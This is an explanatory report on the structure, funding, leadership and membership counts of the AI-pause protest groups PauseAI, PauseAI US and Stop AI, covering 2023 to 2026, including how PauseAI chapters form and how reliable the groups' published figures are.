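# How PauseAI and similar groups are organized, funded and kept going

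## PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI from 2023 to 2026

PauseAI is a protest movement, run mostly by volunteers, that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Joep Meindertsma started it in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023 because he believed that AI threatened humanity's survival. People in more than a dozen countries have since set up national groups under its name. A Dutch foundation, PauseAI Global, coordinates them.

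PauseAI US is an American nonprofit led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. It shares most of PauseAI's demands but is legally separate and has its own leadership. Stop AI is a San Francisco group that two former PauseAI volunteers founded in 2024. Its members practice civil disobedience, openly breaking laws and accepting arrest to draw attention to their cause.

### What a pause means, and who asks for one

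"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which are built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These systems get their abilities from training, in which developers run huge amounts of data through very large banks of specialized chips. In its public statement, PauseAI calls on governments to sign an international treaty that would pause this training. According to its *About Us* page, the pause would end once frontier AI is proven safe and is under democratic control. As worded, the demand applies to future systems and would not switch off the chatbots that people already use.

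Supporters think a pause is feasible because so few people and machines would have to stop. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) estimates that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue AI beyond human level, and that doing so takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex equipment. PauseAI has picked at least one protest target on this reasoning. Its December 2025 newsletter, *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, announced a demonstration in Amsterdam about ASML, the only company that can make the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced AI chips. The protesters wanted ASML to sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium, with a Dutch regulator checking. This reasoning explains why the campaigners think a treaty could be enforced, though it doesn't make governments likely to agree to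 one.

Besides the treaty, the groups ask for slightly different things. PauseAI US campaigns for safeguards in American federal and state law. PauseAI UK wants binding rules on how companies develop advanced models, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, the Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS's report on a November 2026 march in London.

The call for a pause predates these groups, and many others now share it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter that urged AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. PauseAI took its name from that letter, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) in *Fortune*, and the institute has since become its largest single funder.

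By the second half of 2026, organizations with no special history in AI had taken up versions of the idea of a pause. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), an August petition to the European Union's institutions, asks for a temporary pause on dangerous systems until companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. In the United States, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October. Its eighteen listed partners include the climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United and the Women's March, but not PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered the walkout's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. Attendance at a protest for a pause or a freeze therefore doesn't necessarily reflect PauseAI's size.

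### From a chat server to a federation

Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI. Its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The early organization was little more than a server on Discord, an online chat service, where people from different countries met, talked and joined weekly calls. PauseAI still described the server as by far its most active community, with about 100 messages a day, on a legal page that predates its first annual report.

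PauseAI timed protests around international AI summits. It demonstrated at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. By its own account, it organized protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024 and a larger round for the Paris summit in February 2025, when the protests spread to Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This timing suited a movement with a few people in each of many places, because a dozen small protests on the same day attract news coverage that one alone would not.

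PauseAI US registered as a nonprofit corporation in California on 24 January 2024, and PauseAI has been a registered Dutch foundation since that February. PauseAI US was never a legal branch of PauseAI, but this is easy to miss because PauseAI's website lists Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters and names PauseAI US as an example of the national organizations in its network. One critic, commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an essay that PauseAI's leaders published in mid-2026, argued that each group's reputation will affect the other's even though they are legally separate, and that only a change of name would end this.

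Stop AI also began in 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Neither man leads Stop AI today. The group says it removed both in 2025, and by April 2026 it had five co-leaders.

PauseAI's change of leadership was calmer. In December 2025 Maxime Fournes became chief executive, and the founder, Meindertsma, gave up day-to-day leadership but stayed on as chair of the board. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who took a sabbatical because he was worried about AI, joined PauseAI in November 2023 and later led its French chapter. PauseAI credits the chapter with about 30 articles in the French press about its protests. Clémence Peyrot, who succeeded him in France, had managed campaigns at an animal advocacy group. In March 2026 PauseAI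 adopted a charter that turned its loose network into a federation, in which chapters govern themselves but share founding documents and a licence to use the name.

Then the public mood changed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said he personally believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes the protest that followed outside Downing Street on 16 September. The groups gained new supporters rapidly that month, which makes figures from before and after it hard to compare. CiudadCCS estimated that about 1,000 people marched through London with PauseAI UK on 21 November. As of mid-2025, that chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

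### Why a protest movement needs an organization

Most people who worry about AI never do anything about it. Wiblin points out that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the subject is not yet extremely important to them. Politicians have little to fear from an opinion that nobody acts on. For concern to become pressure, someone has to find worried people, give them a task and keep them involved long enough to do it again, and an organization usually does this. PauseAI UK describes its purpose similarly, as turning loose public concern into a political force and keeping up the pressure long enough to matter.

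In the comments under the mid-2026 essay, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia described the difference. The co-founder, who works in IT automation and had never done advocacy, spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician. The first meeting with a politician's staffer went badly. The staffer said no constituent had ever raised AI with them, which seemed impossible to the co-founder because surveys had found that four fifths of Australians were concerned about its negative effects. The co-founder later concluded that concern and outreach are different things. The chapter now gives newcomers sample emails, compares the replies, and offers to send an experienced volunteer with them to a first meeting. In Tasmania, one volunteer got a meeting with a single letter.

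This account comes from the chapter itself, and it shows that organizing produces meetings but not that those meetings lead to laws. The same volunteer says the chapter is still working out how to track which of its actions have any effect.

Another commenter relayed the worry that organizing people could backfire, because once a movement has gathered a lot of political will, more skilful political operators with other aims tend to take control of it. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission. The United States created it to protect the public from the railroads, but the railroads may have ended up using it to suppress competition. AI companies might likewise capture a regulator, shut down their rivals' research and continue their own. PauseAI replied that this danger is real for an amorphous crowd that organizers occasionally "activate" for a small favour, and that the remedy is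 more organization, with one clear demand, many strong ties between members, and a culture that teaches people to expect attempts at capture.

That reply has not been seriously tested yet, but the conditions for a drift in aims exist. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, such as data centres, and says the chapter works to keep its message to politicians and journalists on extinction anyway. This is one person's estimate for one chapter, but if it is close to typical, a good part of the work of PauseAI's organizers is steering people who joined for other reasons.

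### What the groups count

The groups publish many numbers, and the numbers count very different kinds of people.

A **supporter** is someone who has signed a petition, joined a mailing list or entered an online chat server, and who may do nothing more. In February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India, PauseAI Global celebrated 1,000 signatures in *Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026). Those signatories were supporters. The man accused of trying to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 was also a supporter in this minimal sense. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said he had never been a member, and Elmore said he had got no further in onboarding and held no official role. Both statements can be true of someone on the server, because anyone could join it.

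According to the discussion of *One Year of PauseAI UK*, a 2026 review of the British chapter, about 20 people spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 more will fairly reliably come to an event when prompted. All 120 could be counted as volunteers, but the 20 are probably the better starting point for estimating how much work gets done.

An **organizer** is a volunteer or employee who recruits, trains and coordinates others. PauseAI US, for example, advertised for unpaid organizers to run its local groups for five to ten hours a week. A **paying member** pays regular dues to a chapter. According to PauseAI, more than a hundred people in France were paying members by mid-2026.

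A **chapter**, such as PauseAI UK, is a formally recognized unit, usually national, with a core team and duties to the federation. Chapters vary a good deal in how developed they are. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) recalls running the British chapter largely alone a year earlier. By June 2026 it had a deputy director, and several volunteers were launching local groups.

**Retention** is the share of active volunteers or members who are still active after a stated period. If a chapter has 20 volunteers one June and 15 of them are still active the next June, its retention is 75%. **Turnover** is the rate at which active people leave and others replace them. If five newcomers replace the five who left, the chapter still has 20 volunteers, but a quarter of them are new. A group can also grow while losing most of its original volunteers. If it starts the year with 100, loses 60 of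 them and recruits 80 more, it will report 120 at the end of the year, a rise of 20%.

A claim about retention needs to give a period and the percentage of people who stayed active over it, and the groups seldom give either. The British review says that social events strengthen the sense of community that keeps people active "for months and years". That may well be right, and Miller himself has been organizing since the first protest in May 2023. But it is still an impression, and the people who drifted away are no longer there to dispute it.

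Nearly all the available figures come from the groups themselves. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a survey of such organizations from late November, warns that the groups wrote most of the summaries and that nobody has independently verified the claims. Many numbers also appear in fundraising appeals, where groups have an incentive to look large and active. Counts of the same event can differ widely. PauseAI's news page put the London march of February 2026 at around 500 people, PauseAI's leaders later wrote 300, and CiudadCCS reported more than 300.

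Some of the groups' figures are more trustworthy than others. An organization gains little by admitting that its biggest protest drew fewer than 50 people, or that about 20 volunteers do its regular work, so those numbers are probably honest estimates. The size of a march is a poor measure of the size of the group behind it. PauseAI UK, which helped organize the February march, has about 20 regular volunteers.

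## How PauseAI's local groups and national chapters are set up

PauseAI is a federation in which national chapters support local groups, and a small paid central team looks after the shared name and message. The charter of 26 March 2026 (PauseAI Global, 2026) divides the network into three tiers, which differ in how established and accountable a unit is and how much support it receives.

The local group and the chapter are two of the three tiers. PauseAI doesn't name the third on its web pages about its structure. In its instructions for founders, it describes a path from individual to group, community, chapter and, optionally, legal entity. If the tiers follow that path, the third may be a chapter that has incorporated, but this is a guess. For most people in the movement, the step from local group to chapter is the one that matters.

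### Local groups

A local group is an informal gathering of people who want to campaign under PauseAI's name. It can cover one town inside an existing chapter, or a country that has no chapter yet. It needs no formal structure, but either the leader of the national chapter or the Organizing Director at PauseAI Global has to approve it before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the PauseAI website.

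After that, a local group's clearest obligations are to have every member sign a code of conduct and to pass requests from regional media to the national chapter. PauseAI sets monthly targets only for chapters, and it suggests that founders who find them too demanding stay at the informal level.

In return, the group gets flyers, posters, a listing on the website and a PauseAI guide to recruiting volunteers, staging events and building coalitions. Well-run chapters give their groups much more. In Germany, for example, someone from the chapter travels to the city to help with the group's first event.

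### Becoming a chapter

To become a chapter, a group must show it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. Its leaders sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on what each side will do, and its founding documents must be approved.

People who want to start a national chapter first email PauseAI's chief executive. PauseAI Global then meets with them, contacts everyone in the country who has already signed up, and helps them assemble a team and plan a launch. The team has to cover three jobs: overall leadership, communications, and organizing, which means recruiting volunteers and running events. One person can hold several jobs. PauseAI doesn't state who formally decides that a group has become a chapter, but presumably PauseAI Global does, since it is involved from the first email.

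As of March 2026, PauseAI set its chapters these targets:

| How often | Target |
|---|---|
| Weekly | Three or four social media posts |
| Monthly | A planning meeting, with notes sent to PauseAI Global |
| Monthly | A meeting with the Organizing Director |
| Monthly | New sign-ups: at least 5 for a chapter with up to 20 active people, 10 for one with 20 to 50, and 20 for a larger one |
| Monthly | At least 20 signatures on PauseAI's statement or a national equivalent |
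| Monthly | One social event and one campaign action, such as leafleting or meeting an official's staff |
| Quarterly | A public protest or picket |
| Quarterly | A survey of volunteers and the people they know |

The targets are a lot for a small group. Over a year, a chapter with ten active volunteers should gain 60 sign-ups, collect 240 signatures, hold 12 social events, carry out 12 campaign actions, stage four protests and publish more than 150 social media posts. If each volunteer gives three hours a month, the chapter has 30 hours a month for all of it. PauseAI accepts that some chapters will fall short. If a chapter misses the targets for three months without explaining why, the Organizing Director gets in touch, and the chapter either receives help or goes back to being an informal group. A chapter that stays in contact can apparently fall short for longer and keep its status, so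 being a chapter doesn't prove that a group meets the targets.

Chapters get coaching, marketing materials, official email addresses and the chance to apply for small grants. They also receive the details of people in their country who sign up on PauseAI's main website. This saves chapters much of the work of finding people, but it also means that many new volunteers reach them through a form that PauseAI Global runs.

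These rules are new. In the instructions online in February 2026, PauseAI told founders to describe their plans in a Discord channel, contact an "Oversight team" and start making a logo and flyers. It didn't ask for a signed agreement, named officers or monthly figures. PauseAI already expected chapters to follow its strategy, adapted to their own country, but it had little in writing to hold them to it.

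Older chapters therefore formed under looser rules, which makes the total number of chapters hard to interpret. PauseAI's November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, reported new groups in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India and a total of 15 worldwide. By mid-2026 the organization counted more than 15. Yet at about the same time its leaders wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that they had not yet built an organized presence in Asia. Either the Indian group had lapsed or it had never been more than a few people. In early 2026, 12 chapters took part in the first coordinated campaign, and that figure is a better guide to how many were active.

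### What PauseAI Global controls

Every chapter adopts the same founding documents: a set of core values, a mission statement, PauseAI's public positions, guidance on messaging and the code of conduct. Chapters can add to these documents but can't contradict them.

In practice, this gives national chapters a lot of freedom in what they ask for. The Bundestag's *PauseAI Germany* (2026), the chapter's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists the chapter's main demand as a ban under international law on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments would lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus that development is safe and with strong public support. Those two conditions closely match a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. PauseAI regards that statement as closely aligned with its own, but a ban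 on superintelligence differs somewhat from a pause in training the most powerful systems.

Chapters also differ in how much they talk about extinction. One person who attended the London march of February 2026 complained, in the comments under the leaders' essay, that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned it. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Miller defends the British chapter's choice to start with job losses and autonomous weapons, arguing that they are easier to picture and can lead people toward the larger danger. Volunteers in Australia, who keep their own message on extinction, read the complaint about London and asked their representative to raise it at a meeting of the federation. The chapters appear to settle at least some differences this way.

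If talking fails, PauseAI Global can revoke a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name. It also wants to control the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it can withdraw those too, but in mid-2026 it had not finished taking control of them. A chapter that lost its licence might therefore still hold the password to an account with thousands of followers, and PauseAI Global would have to enforce its rights to the name while the chapter kept posting.

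Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads PauseAI Germany, explained in the essay's comments that a local group would bring an important press or policy question to him, and he would take it to PauseAI Global. The chapter's other co-leader is its main lobbyist and the single point of contact for German politicians. Schmidt was answering a commenter who had pointed out that politicians in the civil rights era knew which leaders to call to find out what the movement was asking for. The arrangement gives politicians and journalists a consistent answer, but a local organizer may have to wait for someone else to give it.

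Funding also used to give PauseAI Global influence over its chapters. PauseAI Global paid all of the British chapter's costs until mid-2026, when the federation began to expect chapters to raise their own funds. It has less influence over a chapter with its own donors, so the licence and the accounts now matter more to it.

### Who makes the decisions

Before 2026, a central leadership team of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, with different members coming to each meeting. Volunteer teams did the work. In late 2025, according to PauseAI, each team had a leader, a document describing its responsibilities and its own Discord channel. Much of the decision-making also took place on Discord, and someone who missed a meeting might have had to search through days of chat to learn what the others had agreed.

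Fournes took over from Meindertsma in December 2025, shortly before PauseAI tried out its first coordinated campaign. Ella Hughes, the Organizing Director, was due to leave at the end of the same month, so PauseAI also had to replace its main organizer. Hughes had been its first full-time employee and had brought experience from trade unions.

Three paid executives now make the decisions, according to PauseAI's March 2026 description of its structure. Fournes is responsible for strategy and the budget. Irina Tavera, the Organizing Director, looks after volunteers and chapters and manages the national directors PauseAI Global pays. Jonathan Moody, the Communications Director, handles the media and the movement's message. Under the working rule "if it's not written down, it doesn't exist," they record each significant decision in an online database, with the date, the reasons and the name of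 whoever made it.

A board oversees them. It approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily business. PauseAI's *Legal Information* lists three board members, Meindertsma (the chair), Michiel van den Ingh and Otto Barten. None of them receives a salary for this work.

Experienced volunteers can be invited to join an Advisory Council, which meets every month. Members can argue against a proposal but are expected to support the executives' decision once it is made. The executives also consult chapter leaders before choosing the theme of an international campaign.

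Ordinary members have no vote in PauseAI Global, partly because it is legally a *stichting*, or foundation. According to *The stichting*, a guide from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK), a foundation has no members and its board makes the decisions. The main Dutch alternative is a *vereniging*, or association, whose members may vote on important matters. PauseAI's founders knew about the difference, since an early post on its Discord server, *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, mentions that a foundation doesn't involve membership as an association does. The post's other reasons are practical. The writer lived in the Netherlands, donations would be exempt from tax, and the organization needed a legal entity to receive money. The post doesn't suggest that anyone intended to keep members from voting.

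Members may have more say inside their own chapters. makesense's *Pause IA*, a profile on a French jobs site, describes the French chapter as an association, and what an association's members can vote on depends on its statutes. PauseAI Germany's entry in the lobbying register lists 101 members as of 19 January 2026 but doesn't show whether they elected the two leaders who represent it.

People without a vote can still influence what PauseAI does. A director of PauseAI Australia recalls that a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investors, which would rate companies by how much they add to catastrophic risk. The director liked the idea and raised it at a meeting of representatives from the national chapters. Within minutes, a representative from another country who had experience of climate campaigning warned that AI companies could turn such a scheme into a sham, and gave examples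 from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green they are. The warning changed the discussion without a vote. The executives have the last word if they disagree with the representatives, but it is less clear how such disagreements are handled.

### How a local group starts in Germany

PauseAI's leaders describe the German procedure in more detail than any other, and it shows how much work goes into a single new group.

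1. A possible leader comes forward. This may be someone who already volunteers, or someone the chapter meets through groups devoted to AI safety or to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.
2. A full-time volunteer, whose job is to look after local groups, plans a first event with the people in that city.
3. The same volunteer travels there, hands out flyers with them and helps advertise the event online.
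4. The group holds its event.
5. The group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter starts to track its results in a table of performance indicators.
6. The chapter offers topics and activities for later meetings. Groups can also try their own ideas, and the chapter repeats the successful ones elsewhere.

The chapter also promises to keep a group stable if its leader has to leave. *PauseAI Munich local group kickoff* (2026), posted on 18 May, announced a first event with a short presentation, a discussion and a workshop, in German and for a general audience.

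The third step probably matters most. A person who has never organized anything has to book a room, advertise, speak in public and risk nobody coming. Having someone experienced there on the day removes much of the fear, and the newcomer learns by watching. But the procedure depends heavily on one full-time volunteer. If that person takes a job or runs out of savings, Germany could lose its main way of starting groups, even with willing people in a dozen cities.

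### Germany, the UK and France compared

The British chapter, PauseAI UK, waits longer before it starts a group, launching one when a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers. It gives each group three core activities. The first is giving a standard talk about the dangers of AI, which members can repeat for different audiences and in different places. The second is lobbying local politicians, preferably in person and with as many members as possible. The third is advertising protests and organizing transport to them.

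The first two activities can build support in the group's own city. The third serves the national chapter, which holds its large demonstrations in London. A new organizer in Leeds, for example, can manage these tasks because other people have written the talk and are planning the march. The weakness is that a town with only two keen people may wait a long time. The German method could reach that town earlier, since the visiting volunteer helps recruit more people.

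The French chapter has grown fastest, at least by number of groups. PauseAI's leaders reported in mid-2026 that it had launched ten local groups since December, though a group can be launched in one evening, so that number mostly measures effort. The chapter also held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and asked municipal election candidates to sign AI safety pledges, a campaign that suits a chapter with people in many towns. It turned its G7 summit campaign into a kit that other chapters could reuse. PauseAI doesn't report how many French groups existed before December, how large the ten new ones were, or how many were still meeting by the summer.

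The three chapters are also funded differently. PauseAI Global calls the French chapter its first to support itself, with its own paid staff and membership dues. The British chapter was until recently a division of PauseAI Global, which paid its staff. PauseAI Germany reported to the Bundestag that it received no donations or dues in 2025 and spent nothing on lobbying. It named six people who lobby on its behalf, including its two leaders. By mid-2026 it had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected signatures from 152 professors for a statement calling on the government to support "red lines," or firm limits, on AI.

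The German chapter shows that a group can get politicians to listen with very little money if a few people work at it nearly full time. The French model may last longer, because employees have a contract and a salary to keep them working when enthusiasm fades. The published figures don't show which of the three ways of starting groups works best, because no chapter reports how many of its local groups survive a year.

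### When one or two leaders leave

PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that the early groups were fragile. A group or chapter could end, and sometimes did, because one or two of its main volunteers moved away or became busy for a while. They compare early growth to a random walk, in which small accidents decided the outcome. They don't say how many groups ended this way.

A local group can easily fold when a leader leaves. Suppose a group has two leaders, each with a one in four chance of leaving within a year. If the group needs both of them, it has a 56% chance of lasting the year. If either could carry on alone, the chance rises to 94%. Each leader is just as likely to leave in the second case, but the one who stays knows how to do the other's work and can reach the same people.

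PauseAI's rules only partly solve this problem. A chapter must have a national leader and a communications leader, but one person can hold several posts, so a chapter can follow the rule and still depend on a single volunteer. The British chapter was roughly in this position in 2025, when Miller ran it largely alone. The Organizing Director should at least learn at the monthly meetings when somebody is struggling. For local groups, the best protection PauseAI describes is the German chapter's promise to step in, though PauseAI doesn't explain how the promise has worked in practice.

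The French chapter is the most encouraging case. Fournes built it over two years of unpaid, full-time work, then left to run PauseAI Global, and under his successor it launched the ten groups. But the chapter chose when to change leaders and already had more people and experience than most, unlike a group of five whose founder moves to another city.

The central organization, PauseAI Global, could also fail. It told supporters in mid-2026 that it had money only until October, and soon afterward that a donation should add two months. Fournes wrote that if the money ran out, the organization would go back to being run by volunteers. Local groups might barely notice at first. PauseAI Australia, for example, doesn't rely on the central funds, and one of its directors expected its volunteers to keep working. The central organization's coaching, shared campaigns and help for new chapters would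 be harder to replace.

### Central control or votes for members

PauseAI's leaders argue for combining top-down and bottom-up control. They think a movement run entirely from the top costs too much and has no legitimacy among its supporters, while one run entirely from below is incoherent and easy to take over. They compare the federation to an octopus, whose arms contain most of its neurons and can act without instructions from the brain.

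The case for central control is strongest in an emergency. If a chapter began to excuse violence, PauseAI would want to announce within hours that the chapter no longer spoke for it. A revocable licence allows that, whereas a ballot of members would take weeks. The alternative is a public dispute, like the one PauseAI had with PauseAI US, which is independent of the federation. In the resulting discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, several people suggested that PauseAI might now have to change its own name.

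*The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman's 1972 essay from the women's movement, supports part of PauseAI's reasoning. Freeman argued that a group without formal structure still has leaders, usually a circle of friends who talk to each other outside meetings, and that nobody can remove them because nobody appointed them. She also wrote that when a movement names no spokespeople, journalists choose some, other members resent them, and the movement has no way to replace them. PauseAI's old leadership had some structure, since its teams had named leaders, but an informal circle could easily form in a body of twenty with shifting attendance. Written decisions, defined jobs and a rule about who talks to the press are sensible remedies.

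Besides a clear structure, Freeman wanted groups to choose the people who hold authority democratically, hold them accountable to the group, and rotate tasks so that no one comes to own them. PauseAI has adopted the clear structure but not the elections. Its executives answer to a three-person board and can revoke a chapter's licence, but the published rules give chapters no way to remove an executive or a board member.

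This leaves a gap in PauseAI's defenses. The charter and the licence protect it if a chapter is taken over by people with other aims, but offer little protection if the central organization is. PauseAI has answered that its structure offers some safeguards and that its decision-makers have shown commitment and integrity. That may be true of the present leaders, but chapters need some recourse in case later ones are worse.

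Large associations have combined central coordination with elections before. In *A Nation of Organizers*, Theda Skocpol, Marshall Ganz and Ziad Munson (2000) found that the big membership associations of American history tended to be federations with representative government, in which local groups belonged to a wider body and had a say in running it. This form helped organizers spread linked groups across a growing country. So a federation can give members a say and still grow and keep a common purpose. The comparison is limited because many of those associations grew over decades, while PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass in two or three years.

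PauseAI also has good reason to be wary of giving everyone a vote. Many newcomers, including perhaps half of those in Australia, care more about other complaints than about extinction. If everyone who joined in the rush of September 2026 had been given a vote, people only a few weeks into the movement could have rewritten its purpose. A company or political faction could do the same by sending in a few hundred supporters.

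Elections could instead be limited to chapters with a year of steady work, which would choose one or two board members, while the founding documents keep the mission fixed. A foundation can do this without becoming an association, because its articles set out how board members are appointed. The executives would keep the power to act quickly, and the chapters would gain a formal way to object when they thought the executives had used it badly.

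For now, the chapters' main protection is that PauseAI Global needs them. The chapters supply most of the volunteers and organize most of the protests, and the French chapter can pay its own staff. A chapter that seriously disagreed with PauseAI Global could leave and take many of its people. Leaving will be harder once PauseAI Global controls the domains and accounts, because a departing chapter would then lose its name, website and followers.

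## Who counts as a member, and how many there are

It's hard to tell how many people a departing chapter could take with it, because PauseAI doesn't say whom its published totals include. In a 2025 newsletter, PauseAI reported "over 600 members." By mid-2026 its leaders were writing of "thousands of supporters and volunteers." Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), an article in the local London newspaper Westminster Extra, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026.

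The three figures almost certainly don't all count the same kind of person. If they did, PauseAI would have grown more than thirtyfold in little over a year.

### What makes someone a member

PauseAI's leaders count people as members if they have signed a code of conduct. This is a sensible test, because signing takes a deliberate decision but costs nothing. However, their mid-2026 account of PauseAI's growth doesn't give the number of signatories.

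PauseAI may not have known how many members it had. In 2025 it said that each volunteer team kept its own list of members. Adding up those lists would have counted some people twice and missed those who only went to local meetings. PauseAI also had no way to track how many people took part in its campaigns until early 2026, when it began using Activoice, a tool that helps supporters email their representatives. In mid-2026 it was still setting up a proper contact database.

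Some chapters keep clearer records. The French chapter has a hundred-odd paying members and the German chapter registered 101, so they look about the same size. But the German chapter reported no dues in 2025. French members who lose interest will probably stop paying eventually and drop off the list, whereas German members can stay on theirs for years unless someone checks.

### The Altman suspect and the open chat server

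The man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server, roughly one every three weeks. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI told Goldman that none of the messages contained explicit calls to violence.

By most ordinary definitions, PauseAI was right to say he had never been a member. Nothing in Goldman's article suggests he signed the code of conduct, paid dues or came to a meeting. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US added that the server was separate from the channels where her organization plans its work.

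But a count based on activity would have included him. Many people join a chat server, read a little and never post, so a man with 34 messages looks fairly committed by comparison. PauseAI's leaders haven't explained whether their "thousands of supporters and volunteers" include people on the server. If they do, he was presumably one of them until April. An organization can't fairly count everyone on its server to show its size and then exclude someone who is accused of a crime.

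The suspect had also joined Stop AI's public forum. The group says he introduced himself, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. Estimating the movement's size by adding up forum accounts would therefore have counted him twice, although both groups say he never belonged to them.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, thinks their message matters more than formal membership. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI can't answer that argument by showing that a particular listener never joined. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against treating groups that want regulation or a pause like those that want to destroy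 technology by force.

PauseAI could make it clearer who counts as a member by vetting newcomers before letting them into the server. But that would make it harder for people in countries without a chapter to use the server to find others who share their worry. As long as it stays open, the number of accounts will mostly reflect how many people are curious about the group.

### What the groups had counted by late 2026

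The table gives the latest figure for each kind of count. The groups did the counting themselves, except for the September sign-ups and the November march.

| What is counted | Latest figure | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition signatures | "Thousands," in one campaign | February 2026 | PauseAI |
| Mailing list subscribers | Not in PauseAI's mid-2026 account | – | – |
| Discord accounts | Not in PauseAI's mid-2026 account | – | – |
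| Sign-ups of an unstated kind | Tens of thousands | September 2026 | Unknown; reported by Foot |
| Applications to volunteer | About 200 a month | Mid-2026 | PauseAI |
| Active volunteers | About 20 regulars in the UK, and perhaps 100 more who come to events | June 2026 | PauseAI UK |
| Paying members | More than 100 in France | Mid-2026 | PauseAI |
| Registered members | 101 in Germany | January 2026 | PauseAI Germany |
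| National groups | More than 15 | Mid-2026 | PauseAI |
| People at a protest | About 1,000 in London | 21 November 2026 | Unknown; reported by CiudadCCS |

The petition signatures came from PauseAI's campaign around the AI summit in India, which also produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Emails are an even looser measure of membership than signatures. The French chapter estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 to decision-makers during its campaign on jobs, but a hundred people writing to ten officials each would send about that many.

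Applications to volunteer are more informative, because applicants are offering to do something. Two hundred applications a month is 2,400 a year, or an average of about 13 a month for each of fifteen national groups. PauseAI's leaders wrote that newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, so the number of applicants is a poor guide to how many became volunteers.

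The number of national groups has grown slowly. PauseAI had chapters in 13 countries in 2025, when it reported 600 members, and in a few more than 15 by mid-2026. The mid-2026 figures leave out PauseAI US, which counts its local groups separately.

Nobody has published a worldwide figure for active volunteers, but attendance at PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference, gives a rough idea of the core. Around 60 volunteers came to the first one, in London in June 2025, and around 80 people from fifteen countries came to the next, in Brussels in February 2026. Attendees give up a weekend, and often travel abroad, to get better at organizing. Venue size and the travel budget limit attendance, so these figures are a minimum for the number of committed organizers.

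### The September 2026 sign-ups

Foot wrote that tens of thousands of people had "signed up to the campaign in recent days," but didn't say whether they had signed a petition, joined a mailing list or filled in a form for new volunteers. It is also unclear who counted them, or whether they all lived in Britain. Foot interviewed Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, so the figure may have come from the chapter, but Foot didn't attribute it to anyone.

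It is very unlikely that all 20,000 people were applying to volunteer. At the usual rate of 200 applications a month, that many would take more than eight years. Applications can come much faster in a rush, but people rarely volunteer in such numbers after a few days of frightening news. They do sign petitions and join mailing lists, which is probably what most of them did.

Two small slips also suggest that the newspaper went to press in a hurry. Foot placed the Downing Street protest on a Tuesday, but IBTimes UK dated it to Wednesday 16 September. Foot also described warnings of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade," although Evan Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Neither slip shows that the number of sign-ups is wrong, but that figure is unattributed and, given these slips, needs support from another source.

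PauseAI doesn't appear to have published a new total since then. The surge was clearly real. Miller told Foot that "huge numbers of people" were joining for the first time, and the size of the chapter's next big march suggests that some of them did more than sign up. Even so, about 1,000 people marched in November, which would be one in twenty of those who signed up if 20,000 people in Britain had done so and every marcher was one of them.

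### How many people marched

Outsiders can count protesters too, which is an advantage, though their counts often differ. On 28 February 2026, people marched through the King's Cross area of London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI reported more than 300 marchers in a press release that day, but 500 on its news page. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer for the climate protest group describes marching "with thousands of other people."

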